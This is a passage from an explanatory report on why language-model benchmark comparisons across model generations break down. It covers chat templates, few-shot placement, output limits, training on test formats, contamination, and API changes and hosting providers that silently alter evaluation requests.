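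Even after agreeing on code, developers chose their own prompts. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), Stanford CRFM complained that developers reported scores from non-standard prompts, citing Google's announcement of Gemini Ultra as an example. It reran the models with one simple prompt and published every prompt and prediction.

### When a template helps and when it hurts

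In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) found that native chat templates made three chat models better at judging job applicants. They built 102 synthetic candidates for 17 occupations and had each model score every résumé separately. They measured validity, the share of pairs in which the stronger candidate gets the higher score.

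| Validity | Raw prompt | Native template |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.622 | 0.781 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.321 | 0.551 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.287 | 0.576 |

Ties count as failures. A model that gave random scores without ties would reach 0.5, so the two lowest results suggest that these models often gave both candidates the same score. Part of the template's benefit may be that it made the models use more of the scale. The template could also change how models rank. With the raw prompt, Mistral-7B scored 0.644, which is higher than Llama-3.1-8B's score with the raw prompt but much lower than Llama's score with the template. Chen and Xiao did not run Mistral with its own template, so the table doesn't show which model is better when each uses its native format.

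Westerhoff and colleagues found the opposite on mathematics. They ran 200 questions with and without the template, keeping the wording of the prompt fixed. Accuracy fell for all six chat models, by 0.5 points for Qwen3-8B and from 40% to 1% for Qwen3-32B.

Differences between the tasks explain much of this conflict. A résumé screener only has to produce a score. In the mathematics test, the model had to put its final answer in a box within 50 tokens, with thinking switched off. A template makes a chat model more likely to explain before answering, as it would for a user, and 50 tokens are often too few for both the explanation and the boxed answer. The results therefore show that templates can hurt performance under a tight length limit, but they are weak evidence that templates make models worse at mathematics.

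Special markers may also matter less than a clear request. *The Price of Format* (2025) tested fine-tuned models on the 805 open-ended questions of AlpacaEval and used a reward model, which scores response quality, to pick the best of 32 responses. The full template beat a minimal prompt, but a plain-language instruction without the template beat both.

### Qwen with and without its template

*As a Language Model* (2026) points out that running the same weights with and without a template separates the effect of the format from that of the weights. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for two generations of Qwen on MATH-500 in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, so their results can be used to compare the models both across generations and with and without a template.

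| MATH-500 accuracy (%) | No template | Template | Effect of template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 67.6 | 40.0 | −27.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 70.8 | 67.2 | −3.6 |
| Change between base models | +3.2 | +27.2 | |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat | 72.8 | 72.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, chat | 62.6 | 63.2 | +0.6 |
| Change between chat models | −10.2 | −9.0 | |

With the chat template, the newer base model scores 27 points higher than the older one. Without it, the gain is about as large as the standard error of the difference, so most of the 27-point gain comes from how well each base model handles a chat format.

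For the chat models, the template hardly changes the scores, but the newer model, Qwen3-8B, scores about 10 points lower with both prompt formats. Wu and colleagues limited every reply to 4,096 tokens, which may have cut off many of Qwen3-8B's solutions because it often reasons at length. Similar results from two prompt formats do not rule out a problem with a setting they share, such as this limit.

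The effect also varies between tests. On MinervaMath, a set of 272 problems, the template raised the Qwen2.5-7B chat model from 18.0% to 23.5%.

Base models differ in whether they need a template. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave base models 500 mathematics questions and counted how often they tried to answer instead of just continuing the text. Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with a template, while Qwen2.5 models answered every time without one. Liu and colleagues suggest that Qwen's developers included questions and answers joined as plain text in pre-training, which would make a bare question a familiar format. Templates also lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, from 69.0% with a bare question to 50.6% with Qwen's template and 0% with the R1-Zero template.

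Wu and colleagues offer another explanation, that Qwen2.5 had memorised many of the problems. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem without a template, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word. It correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems without the template, but only 20.2% with it. The template therefore makes it harder for the model to recall memorised problems, and the higher score without it may overstate the model's ability. Both explanations could be true.

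The Qwen result does not hold in every study of Qwen models. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) compared three settings on a multilingual version of MATH-500, and the Qwen2.5 base models it tested did best with the template of Qwen's chat models.

One proposal is to drop templates whenever a comparison includes both base and chat models, so that all of them receive the same text. *LLM DNA* (2025) calls this fairer because removing the template improved its results by 1–3%, but its task was to identify which models are related. The résumé results show that the same policy can seriously understate what a chat model can do.

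### Worked examples

Worked examples can teach a model how to solve a task or just show it how to write the answer. Westerhoff and colleagues tested an example that could only show the answer format, the question "What is 1+1?" answered with 2 in a box. With its template but no example, Qwen3-8B scored 5.1% on 10,000 mathematics questions, and 91.2% of its replies contained no box. With the example, it scored 30.0%. When the researchers left out the example and instead began the model's reply with the opening of a box, it scored 31.6%. The example had raised the score by showing the model how to format its answer.

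The evaluator can put an example in the same message as the question, or present it as an earlier exchange, with the example question in a user's turn and its answer in an assistant's turn. Westerhoff and colleagues tried both, though in separate experiments.

| Accuracy (%) | No template, 200 questions | Template, example in same message, 200 questions | No template, 10,000 questions | Template, example in earlier turns, 10,000 questions |
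|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 22.5 | 7.0 | 19.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.0 | 20.0 | 22.6 | 21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.0 | 36.5 | 37.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.0 | 33.5 | 33.7 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.0 | 1.0 | 34.8 | 51.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.5 | 2.5 | 19.2 | 18.8 |

The template lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score by 18 points when the example was in the same message, but by only 0.4 when the example was in earlier turns. For Qwen3-32B, moving the example to earlier turns changed a loss of 39 points into a gain of 16.6. An assistant turn that contains only a boxed number shows the model what its replies should look like, which probably explains much of the difference. The wording of the instruction and the grading code also changed between the two experiments, so the difference may not be due to the example's placement alone.

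Most of Qwen3-32B's gain came from completing more answers. Without the template, 38.6% of its replies had no boxed answer, compared with 0.2% with the template and the example in earlier turns. Among replies with a boxed answer, accuracy was about 57% without the template and 51.5% with it, but the boxed answers without the template were mostly to easier questions.

Placement also matters in longer conversations. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) tested three Qwen models on tasks that involve calling software tools over several turns. The models scored about 6–8% higher when they received the history as separate turns than when they received it in one user message.

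"Five-shot" therefore doesn't fully describe a protocol for chat models. The five examples could be presented as raw text, in one long message or as five earlier exchanges, and anyone reporting a result should specify which.

Examples can also lower a score. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% over five mathematics benchmarks when given only the question, but 23.8% when given four worked examples as well. Memorised problems may account for some of that gap. In 2025, DeepSeek advised users of its reasoning model, R1, to leave out examples, saying that few-shot prompts consistently made the model perform worse.

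### "Think step by step"

Evaluators began adding "think step by step" to prompts because older models often gave an answer without working it out. If a newer model already writes out its working, the phrase has less to add. Suppose a model does so unprompted on a fraction r of the questions, and that working raises accuracy by d points wherever the model writes it. The phrase can then add at most

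(1 − r) × d

points. An older model with r = 0 and d = 20 gains 20 points. A newer one with r = 0.9 and d = 40 gains only 4, although reasoning helps it twice as much. These numbers are invented, but r does vary this widely, as Ariel and colleagues found on GSM8K. A shrinking benefit from the phrase is therefore no sign that reasoning has become less useful.

For a model that tends to write out its reasoning, the limit on output length can matter far more than the prompt's wording. Westerhoff and colleagues raised Qwen3-32B's limit from 50 to 1,024 tokens without changing the prompt, which still asked for only the final answer. Accuracy rose from 16.6% to 70.6% on the second-hardest of five difficulty levels. On the easiest level, where most answers already fit within 50 tokens, it rose from 63.2% to 71.6%.

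There is little direct evidence on the effect of the phrase. Qwen's mathematics template, which includes an instruction to reason step by step, did worse than a bare question in tests by Liu and colleagues. But the template also added role markers, so the result does not isolate the effect of the instruction. None of these experiments varies only the phrase in a model with its reasoning mode on. Most of the numbers on worked examples also come from base models or from chat models with thinking off, and they may not hold for current reasoning models.

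### Are newer models less sensitive to wording?

Newer models can still be sensitive to how an evaluator phrases a request. In Epoch AI's gpt-oss runs, changing the prompt and temperature made no more difference than repeating the test. But when Westerhoff and colleagues tried six prompts on their mathematics questions, the newest and largest model, Qwen3-32B, varied most, from 0.5% to 51.4%. Qwen3-8B ranged from 5.1% to 33.7%, and the older Llama-3.2-3B only from 16.0% to 19.4%.

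The 50-token limit inflated Qwen3-32B's range, because the wording affected whether the model finished within it. With enough tokens to finish, models would probably be less sensitive to wording. The base models that Wu and colleagues tested don't show a clear trend between generations either. The template lowered Qwen3-4B's score on MATH-500 by 30.4 points, about as much as it lowered the older Qwen2.5-7B's, but it lowered Qwen3-14B's by only 0.6.

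To measure sensitivity, an evaluator first needs to subtract the noise. If V₁ is the score variance across prompts, with one run each, and V₂ is the variance across reruns of one prompt, then wording accounts for roughly V₁ − V₂. A score near 100% also hides sensitivity, because there is little room for one prompt to score higher than another. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) found this ceiling effect when it scored models by ranking the answer options. The differences between some of its training methods shrank, so it used generated text as its main measure.

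Even if newer models are less sensitive on average, the best wording for an old model may not suit a new one. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* compared fine-tuned models and found that the best single prompt template was the same for only about 30% of datasets. A prompt carefully tuned on an old model can therefore put its successor at a disadvantage. It is unclear how far this applies to the strongest models of 2026, since most of the experiments on templates and wording used open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

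Individual answers can also be unstable when the average is stable. Chen and Xiao rewrote each résumé in four ways that kept the candidate's qualifications the same, for example by making it wordier or more polished. With its native template, Llama-3.1-8B had the highest validity of the language models they tested, but 29.6% of its decisions between two candidates changed when the résumés were rewritten. With the raw prompt, 35.7% changed. For Gemma-2-2B, the template raised the rate from 36.3% to 45.6%, even though it doubled the model's validity.

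## Newer models trained on the test's format

The format faults described so far mostly lowered newer models' scores, but a fixed prompt can also favour a newer model, because its developer may have trained it on many similar questions. A model trained on thousands of four-option questions can easily match an answer to its letter. An older model trained mainly on web pages may have learned the same facts and still choose letters almost at random. Repeating the old test exactly does not remove this advantage.

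In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use the term "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about evaluation tasks during training. For example, the developers of Qwen 1.5 mixed instruction data (requests paired with suitable replies) into pre-training, and those of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pre-training data to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by testing candidates on benchmarks. Choosing mixtures this way can increase the share of test-like text even if nobody adds it on purpose. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider all of these practices acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

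### Task practice and leaked questions

Contamination is a different problem, in which the test questions themselves get into the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models can recite whole benchmark questions and their official answers that were not in the prompt. In one programming task, a model stated all four vocal ranges used in the hidden tests, although the instructions mentioned none of them. The model is unlikely to have learned such details from general programming practice.

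Fresh questions can expose this kind of memory. *VeRA* (2026) changes the inputs of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, but keeps the computation the same. When Gemini 3 Pro wrote the new versions, average accuracy fell by 12.8 points on the 2024 problems and by 6.9 on the 2025 ones. Less convenient numbers might explain part of both drops. The larger drop on the 2024 problems, which had been public longer, suggests that the models remembered some of them.

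But fresh questions do not remove the effect of task training. A model trained on many competition problems will also do better on new ones, so measuring that effect requires a different method.

### The advantage at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. They counted a model as newer if its training date was after November 2023, because technical reports began to mention these training practices in late 2023. To avoid crediting newer models for extra computing power, they estimated each model's pre-training compute as six times its parameters times its training tokens. They then fitted this equation separately for each benchmark:

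A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

- A is the model's accuracy, as a fraction.
- C is its pre-training compute, in arithmetic operations.
- cₑ is the value of log C at which accuracy starts to rise above chance.
- α is the gain in accuracy for each unit of log C beyond that point.
- N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one.
- θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal compute.
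- r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.25 on MMLU and about 0 on GSM8K.
- ε is random variation.

The estimate of θ was 0.073 on MMLU and 0.191 on GSM8K, meaning that newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones with the same compute. Both differences were statistically significant. The equation assumes, as a simplification, that the advantage is the same at every level of compute, but it accounted for at least 90% of the variation in scores on each benchmark.

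The result does not depend on the exact month. Newer models led by 7.4 points on MMLU and 15.8 on GSM8K when the split was moved to September 2023, and by 5.6 and 14.6 points when it was moved to January 2024. When the researchers divided the models by language instead of date, those trained on both English and Chinese led those trained mainly on English by 9.2 points on MMLU and 12.5 on GSM8K. The two groupings overlap, but the language result suggests that the date split partly reflects differences between developers.

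θ also leaves out any progress that came from using more compute or from making models cheaper to run. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which had about the same pre-training compute but is nearly nine times as large. The regression treats the two as equals, though the smaller model costs far less to use.

### Giving every model the same practice

The remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same task data before testing it, which changes the models but not the protocol. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. They trained each model on the data three times.

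After this training, newer models scored 0.5 points lower than older ones on MMLU, and the gap on GSM8K was also about half a point. Neither difference was statistically significant. Older models gained much more from the training than newer ones, and some went from chance to well above it. The pattern was similar for 36 chat and instruction-tuned models, where the gap shrank from 6.3 points to 0.1 on MMLU and from 15.4 to 2.7 on GSM8K.

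The fine-tuning settings could have suited the older models better. To check, the researchers picked the best learning rate for each newer model on MMLU and kept the older models' rates unchanged. The newer models' advantage moved from −0.5 to +0.5 points, which is still negligible.

They also tried to recreate the original gap by fine-tuning older models on the task data for one pass and comparing them with the same models before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned versions led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the real newer models had. When they fine-tuned both groups further, the gap shrank to 0.6 points on each benchmark. A classifier given only compute and GSM8K accuracy could tell older models from newer ones 73.9% of the time, but only 52.5% of the time, close to chance, after the older models were fine-tuned.

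These experiments show that task training alone can produce a gap this large, but they do not prove that it produced all of the real gap. In a further regression, the researchers estimated how much of the newer models' advantage had other causes. The estimate for GSM8K was zero, with a standard error of 3.2 points, so other improvements worth up to about 6 points remain compatible with the data. For MMLU, the estimate was −0.4 with a standard error of 0.9, so only much smaller improvements are compatible with the data.

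The remedy also depends on every model getting enough practice for its earlier training to stop mattering. This may not happen when the practice questions differ from the test. The researchers tested their already fine-tuned models on five harder benchmarks.

| Newer models' advantage (points) | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
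| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The remaining gaps on MMLU-Pro and MATH were statistically significant. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut the MMLU-Pro questions to four options, fine-tuning reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. The mismatch in format therefore explains part of the MMLU-Pro gap. Real progress on harder questions could explain the rest, but this experiment cannot separate the two effects.

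### The same questions without letters

Changing the question format gives more direct evidence about what the newer models had learned. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, normally use a cloze format, in which the model does not see the list of options and the evaluation scores the text of each answer instead of its letter. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran both benchmarks this way and then as lettered questions in the style of MMLU. The table gives the gap between newer and older models at equal compute.

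| Size of the gap (points) | Cloze | Lettered options | Lettered options, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Only the two gaps in the middle column were statistically significant, and the newer models led in both. In this crossed comparison, almost all of their 12-point lead on ARC comes from the interaction between model group and test format. The reverse format change, to cloze scoring, reduced their lead on MMLU from about 7 points to less than 1.

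Skill at lettered questions explains the newer models' lead on ARC better than memorisation does. If they had memorised the questions, they should have kept some of that lead in the cloze format, but they didn't. They could have memorised only the answer letters, but that wouldn't explain why the older models nearly caught up after being trained on other questions.

The same skill affects claims about emergence, the sudden appearance of an ability once models reach a certain size. On MMLU, older models scored near chance until pre-training compute reached about 1.3 × 10²² operations. After these models were fine-tuned on 64,000 examples, the threshold was 5.6 × 10²⁰, about 23 times lower. Someone who looked only at the original scores would have concluded that small older models lacked knowledge they actually had.

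### Rankings after equal practice

Fine-tuning also changes model rankings. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that it moved models by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K, with one model moving 21 places. The Qwen 1.5 models beat the Llama 2 and Pythia models at equal compute on both benchmarks before fine-tuning, but afterward none of the three families was clearly better.

If different amounts of practice distort rankings, equal practice should make rankings agree more across benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this on 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training set, then ranked the models on each benchmark.

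They measured agreement with Kendall's τ. Ignoring ties, τ is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so the share of model pairs ranked in the same order rose from 76% to 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. Among the mathematics benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

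This agreement seems to reflect something the base models already had, rather than fine-tuning having made all the models alike. Zhang and colleagues measured how well each base model, before fine-tuning, predicted text from 2025, which was too recent for any of the models to have seen in training. The resulting ranking agreed with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. For instruction-tuned models, the average τ was only 0.51.

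The average of 0.76 probably slightly overstates how well the method works. Zhang and colleagues dropped six benchmarks because fine-tuning gave odd results on them, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. Their models also ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and benchmark rankings agree more readily when models differ that much in size than when they are close rivals. After fine-tuning, a single underlying factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, and that factor rose with pre-training compute. The corrected rankings may therefore mostly show which models had more compute.

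### Where the remedy stops working

Evaluators can fine-tune a model only if they have access to its weights or the provider offers a fine-tuning service. Some commercial providers make this difficult. Zhang and colleagues argue that the fault then lies with the provider, but evaluators who want to compare closed models today still face the difficulty. Even with access, fine-tuning takes a lot of compute. In the original study, it took about 10,000 GPU hours, compared with 400 for running the tests.

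Many benchmarks also lack a training set, and the choice of substitute can change the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its score on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

Wang and Heckel therefore replaced the training set with reinforcement learning on the test questions. In the first stage, the model trains on one question with a known answer to learn the format. In the second, it answers each test question many times, and the training rewards answers that match the majority, without using the correct answers. Using a different question in the first stage changed the MATH-500 score by less than a point. In a trial on GSM8K, the method took 6.6 times as long as a plain test, compared with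 32 times for ordinary fine-tuning.

They applied this to models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B for mathematical reasoning. These models had led the base model by 27 points on average, but the lead almost vanished after the extra practice. However, versions trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept their advantage.

The size of this effect is uncertain for two reasons. The 27-point lead came from scores in earlier papers, while the later scores all came from Wang and Heckel's own runs, so part of the change may be due to the difference in protocol. Wu and colleagues also found that the Qwen model had memorised many MATH-500 problems, and practising on those problems could have helped it recall the answers. Memorisation is less likely to explain the Llama results. Practice raised a 3B base model from 0.6% to 40.5% on MATH-500, while a version with mathematics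 training went from 50.0% to 46.3%, reducing the gap from 49 points to 6.

Majority voting rewards answers that agree, even when they are wrong. In a test of clinical diagnosis, one Qwen model that skipped the first stage learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its replies. Wang and Heckel also say the method does not suit code generation, where agreement between answers is a poor guide to correctness.

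Giving models equal practice is even harder for long agent tasks, which Wang and Heckel leave to future work. Each practice attempt may take many steps, and the evaluator needs a working environment and a reliable way to score the outcome. Developers can give a model the same kind of advantage by training it with a particular harness, but none of these studies tests whether equal practice would remove that advantage.

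Even when the remedy works, it measures a model's potential after training rather than its performance as released. On the diagnosis test, Gemma-3-1B scored 21.9% as released and 42.3% after Wang and Heckel's procedure. A hospital that planned to train the model on its own cases would want the second score, but one that planned to use it unchanged would need the first.

### Is task training a real gain in ability?

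Improvement that comes from training on a test's format is arguably still real improvement. A person who needs help with word problems benefits from a model that can solve them, whether that ability came from a better architecture or from more practice. Developers can pursue such gains openly. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks pre-training documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and keeps the closest ones. If those documents teach the subject, a model that learns from them has become more capable in the ordinary sense.

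Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare task training to the altitude training that prepared some runners for the thin air at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers did not ban it, and athletes came to value it. The researchers use this comparison to argue for giving every model the same preparation. But it also supports the view that preparation is a real improvement, since altitude training made those runners faster in Mexico City.

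Another view is that a benchmark score should measure something broader than the benchmark. People use MMLU as a test of knowledge, but the newer models' lead nearly disappeared when they no longer had to choose a letter. They had become better at multiple-choice questions without knowing noticeably more than older models trained with similar compute. Counting that lead as progress in knowledge would be a mistake, although the skill is real and occasionally useful.

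GSM8K is harder to interpret because practicing word problems also develops the ability the test is meant to measure. The 600,000 examples probably taught the older models some mathematics as well as the expected form of an answer. The older models caught up, which shows that they could learn the task with relatively little training, but not that they could already do it. The 19-point advantage is therefore better evidence of a real gain than the 7 points on MMLU, at least for someone who uses the models as released. Most of that advantage is irrelevant to a developer who will fine-tune the model on mathematics anyway.

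## API changes that block exact replication

All the comparisons so far require the new model to accept the old request, but commercial models often don't, because providers remove or change API features as they release new models. Some changes make the old request fail with an error, so the evaluator knows that strict replication is impossible. Other changes leave the request valid but alter what it does. The run then finishes with an ordinary-looking score, and the evaluator may not notice the change.

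### Requests that fail

Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists several requests that worked on Claude Opus 5 but fail on Opus 5.5. Anthropic had already removed other features in Opus 4.6 and 4.7. In the table, "thinking" is Anthropic's term for the reasoning a model produces before it answers. Structured output is an API feature that makes a reply fit a given data format.

| Request that now fails | Old test that it breaks | Nearest substitute |
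|---|---|---|
| Thinking switched off (Opus 5.5) | Answers without any reasoning | Low effort and a higher output limit |
| Fixed thinking budget (since Opus 4.7) | Scores plotted against thinking tokens | Effort levels |
| Forced tool call (Opus 5.5) | Tests that collect every answer through a tool | Optional tool calls with a strict format, or structured output |
| Prefilled start to the answer (since Opus 4.6) | Tests that begin the reply, for example with "The answer is" | Structured output or an instruction |
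| Temperature other than the default (since Opus 4.7) | Tests at temperature 0, or with deliberately varied samples | Repeated runs at the default |
| Older computer-use tool (Opus 5.5) | Agent tests that control a desktop | The new toolset, with changes to the harness |
| Thinking sent back after an edit to earlier messages (Opus 5.5) | Agent tests whose harness rewrites the history | A harness that only adds messages |

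Most of these substitutes change what the test measures. At low effort, the model still controls when and how much it thinks, so a test of unaided recall may let it reason on some questions. Ariel and colleagues' method for measuring unaided answers can't work on Opus 5.5, because thinking is always on and the model doesn't accept a prefilled start to its response. Structured output can set the answer's format, but the model may still reason before answering.

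A forced tool call guaranteed that the model would submit its answer through the tool. If the call is optional, the model may reply in text instead. If the grader counts those replies as wrong, they lower the score just as unparsed replies do. For example, if the model calls the tool 90% of the time and 80% of its submitted answers are correct, it scores 72%.

Losing the temperature setting probably matters less. Evaluators often chose temperature 0 so that a rerun would give the same replies, but Anthropic notes that this setting never guaranteed identical outputs. Evaluators can also run a test several times at the default temperature to see how much the score varies. However, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, API version 2026-10-21 rejects the setting for every model, so evaluators can't use that version to repeat an old model's run at temperature 0.

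Whether a request fails can also depend on the account and the platform. The older computer-use tool still works with Opus 5.5 on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud platform, but not on Anthropic's API. If a harness edits earlier messages and then sends back the thinking that followed them, the request fails by default for accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. For older accounts, it fails only if the evaluator has asked for strict checking. Two laboratories could therefore run the same harness on the same model, and only one would get an error.

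OpenAI has made similar changes. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* states that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol no longer accept the effort setting "none", and recommends "low" instead. When reasoning is on, developers must also remove the temperature setting and any request for token probabilities. Developers can't turn off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra, so evaluators have to parse its written answers rather than use letter scoring.

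Both models also require the Responses API, OpenAI's newer interface, for tool calls. An agent test built on the older Chat Completions interface therefore fails even if its tools and instructions are still suitable. OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* also lists a change that is only an inconvenience. A single request can no longer return several replies, so the evaluator has to send separate requests.

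### Requests that run differently

A request that leaves out the effort setting runs at high effort on Claude Opus 5 and at medium on Opus 5.5. An evaluator who changes only the model name in such a request therefore tests the newer model at lower effort. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* warns that the default is high again on Fable 5.2 and that the change produces no error. A chart of all three models at their defaults could show a dip at Opus 5.5 partly because of its lower effort setting.

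Setting the effort level explicitly removes this problem but doesn't hold the amount of reasoning fixed. At the same level, Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5, especially at the two highest levels. To compare the models at equal cost or equal reasoning, an evaluator needs to run each model at several levels and record the tokens it uses.

The same output limit can also leave room for a shorter answer in newer models. Opus 4.8 answered without thinking unless the request turned thinking on, whereas Opus 5 thinks by default. The thinking counts towards the same limit as the answer, even if the API hides its text. Since Opus 4.7, Anthropic has also used a new tokeniser, which divides the same text into up to 35% more tokens. In the worst case, a limit of 1,000 tokens now holds as much text as about 740 tokens did before.

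Prompt wording no longer reliably keeps the reply within the token limit. A line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually stopped Fable 5.1 from thinking, but in Anthropic's tests it didn't stop Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above. With a small limit, the model can use all its tokens on thinking and return no answer, as Qwen3-8B did in Verma's test.

Even a complete reply can have a different structure. Opus 5 can return one or more thinking blocks before the answer, which breaks code that reads the first block as the answer. Opus 5.5 also puts the short notes it writes between tool calls into thinking blocks, whose text is empty by default. An evaluator grading how well an agent reports its progress would not see these notes unless they requested the text through a display setting.

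A test harness can also miss refusals. When a safety classifier declines a request to Opus 5.5, the API reports success and gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping. Opus 5 had a cybersecurity classifier, and Opus 5.5 adds one for biology, so refusals could lower its score on a biology test. Anthropic offers an automatic fallback that sends a declined request to another model, which is useful in an application but would credit one model with another's answers in a test.

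### Reasoning that the harness must send back

In a typical agent test, the model calls a tool, the harness returns the result and the model continues. A reasoning model may think before each call, and the API returns that thinking in blocks. The harness has to send the blocks back unchanged for the model to use its earlier reasoning in later steps, so a harness that keeps only the visible text loses that reasoning.

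According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a returned thinking block is usable only if the earlier conversation is the same and the current model can read blocks from the model that wrote it. For some models, the block must also come from the same account or a linked one. If the model or account doesn't match, the API drops the block without an error. A second laboratory that replays stored Fable 5.2 conversations from its own account therefore tests the model without its earlier reasoning, even though the visible messages are identical.

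OpenAI changed a related default in GPT-5.6. Earlier models used only the current turn's reasoning by default, but GPT-5.6 uses any available reasoning from all turns. In a test with several turns, the same request can therefore give GPT-5.6 access to reasoning that its predecessor didn't have.

Some evidence suggests that these differences affect scores. OpenAI reports a 3% improvement on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, when a reasoning model such as GPT-5 uses the Responses API instead of Chat Completions with the same prompt and setup. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reported a larger gap of 23 points on tau-bench, a set of customer service tasks, between its own API implementation and the standard Chat Completions format.

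The Responses API can carry reasoning from turn to turn, which may explain OpenAI's gain, but the two interfaces also differ in other ways. Epoch AI doesn't give a cause for MiniMax's gap. To isolate the effect of lost reasoning, a researcher would have to run one model through one API, with and without its earlier thinking. Even so, if an evaluator compares GPT-6 Astra's score from the Responses API with GPT-5's old score from Chat Completions, part of the gain may come from the interface.

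A bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows how losing earlier reasoning can affect a model's behaviour. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that on March 26, 2026, Anthropic made a change to delete old thinking when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. The bug made Claude Code repeat the deletion on every later turn. The model had less and less memory of why it had made earlier choices, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10 but gave no figure for its effect on scores.

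The company's internal evaluations did not reproduce the problem at first. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which an automated benchmark run would rarely include. Two unrelated internal experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce.

Claude Code had two other faults that spring. In March, Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium, and in April it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. The instruction had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic later removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. None of the three changes affected the API, so a benchmark that called the models directly would have missed them all.

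### Routers and hosting companies

Many evaluators reach models through software that converts a request into each provider's format. This software can silently change a request that would otherwise fail. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes a fix in an agent framework that does this. If a request ends with a prefilled answer and the Claude model doesn't support prefilling, the framework adds a user message at the end. The request succeeds, but the model replies to the added message instead of continuing the answer.

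OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, removes some settings that a provider doesn't support, including the one that selects OpenAI's more intensive "pro" reasoning. This keeps an application running when it falls back to another model, but a benchmark script could record that it requested pro mode even though the model never received the setting.

Epoch AI found a similar fault while testing open models on GPQA-Diamond. Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning effort setting from OpenRouter for gpt-oss, and the model performed the same at all three effort levels. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that extra reasoning didn't help.

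Epoch AI found that fault when it ran each of several open models through different hosting providers, keeping everything else constant and averaging four runs. Scores differed between providers for every model tested. Some providers returned empty or incomplete replies before reaching the token limit, and others enforced a lower limit than they advertised. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens for this test, so Epoch AI excluded providers that allowed fewer. Rate limits and ten-minute timeouts caused further failures.

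Epoch AI considers the provider, rather than the prompt or temperature, the largest source of variation in results, especially for open models. Part of the provider effect comes from the experiment's scoring, because Epoch AI retried a failed request up to three times and then counted it as a wrong answer. For its public benchmark results, Epoch AI normally resolves all errors before reporting a score. Careful reruns can remove rate-limit errors, but a reply cut short by the provider may look like an ordinary wrong answer.

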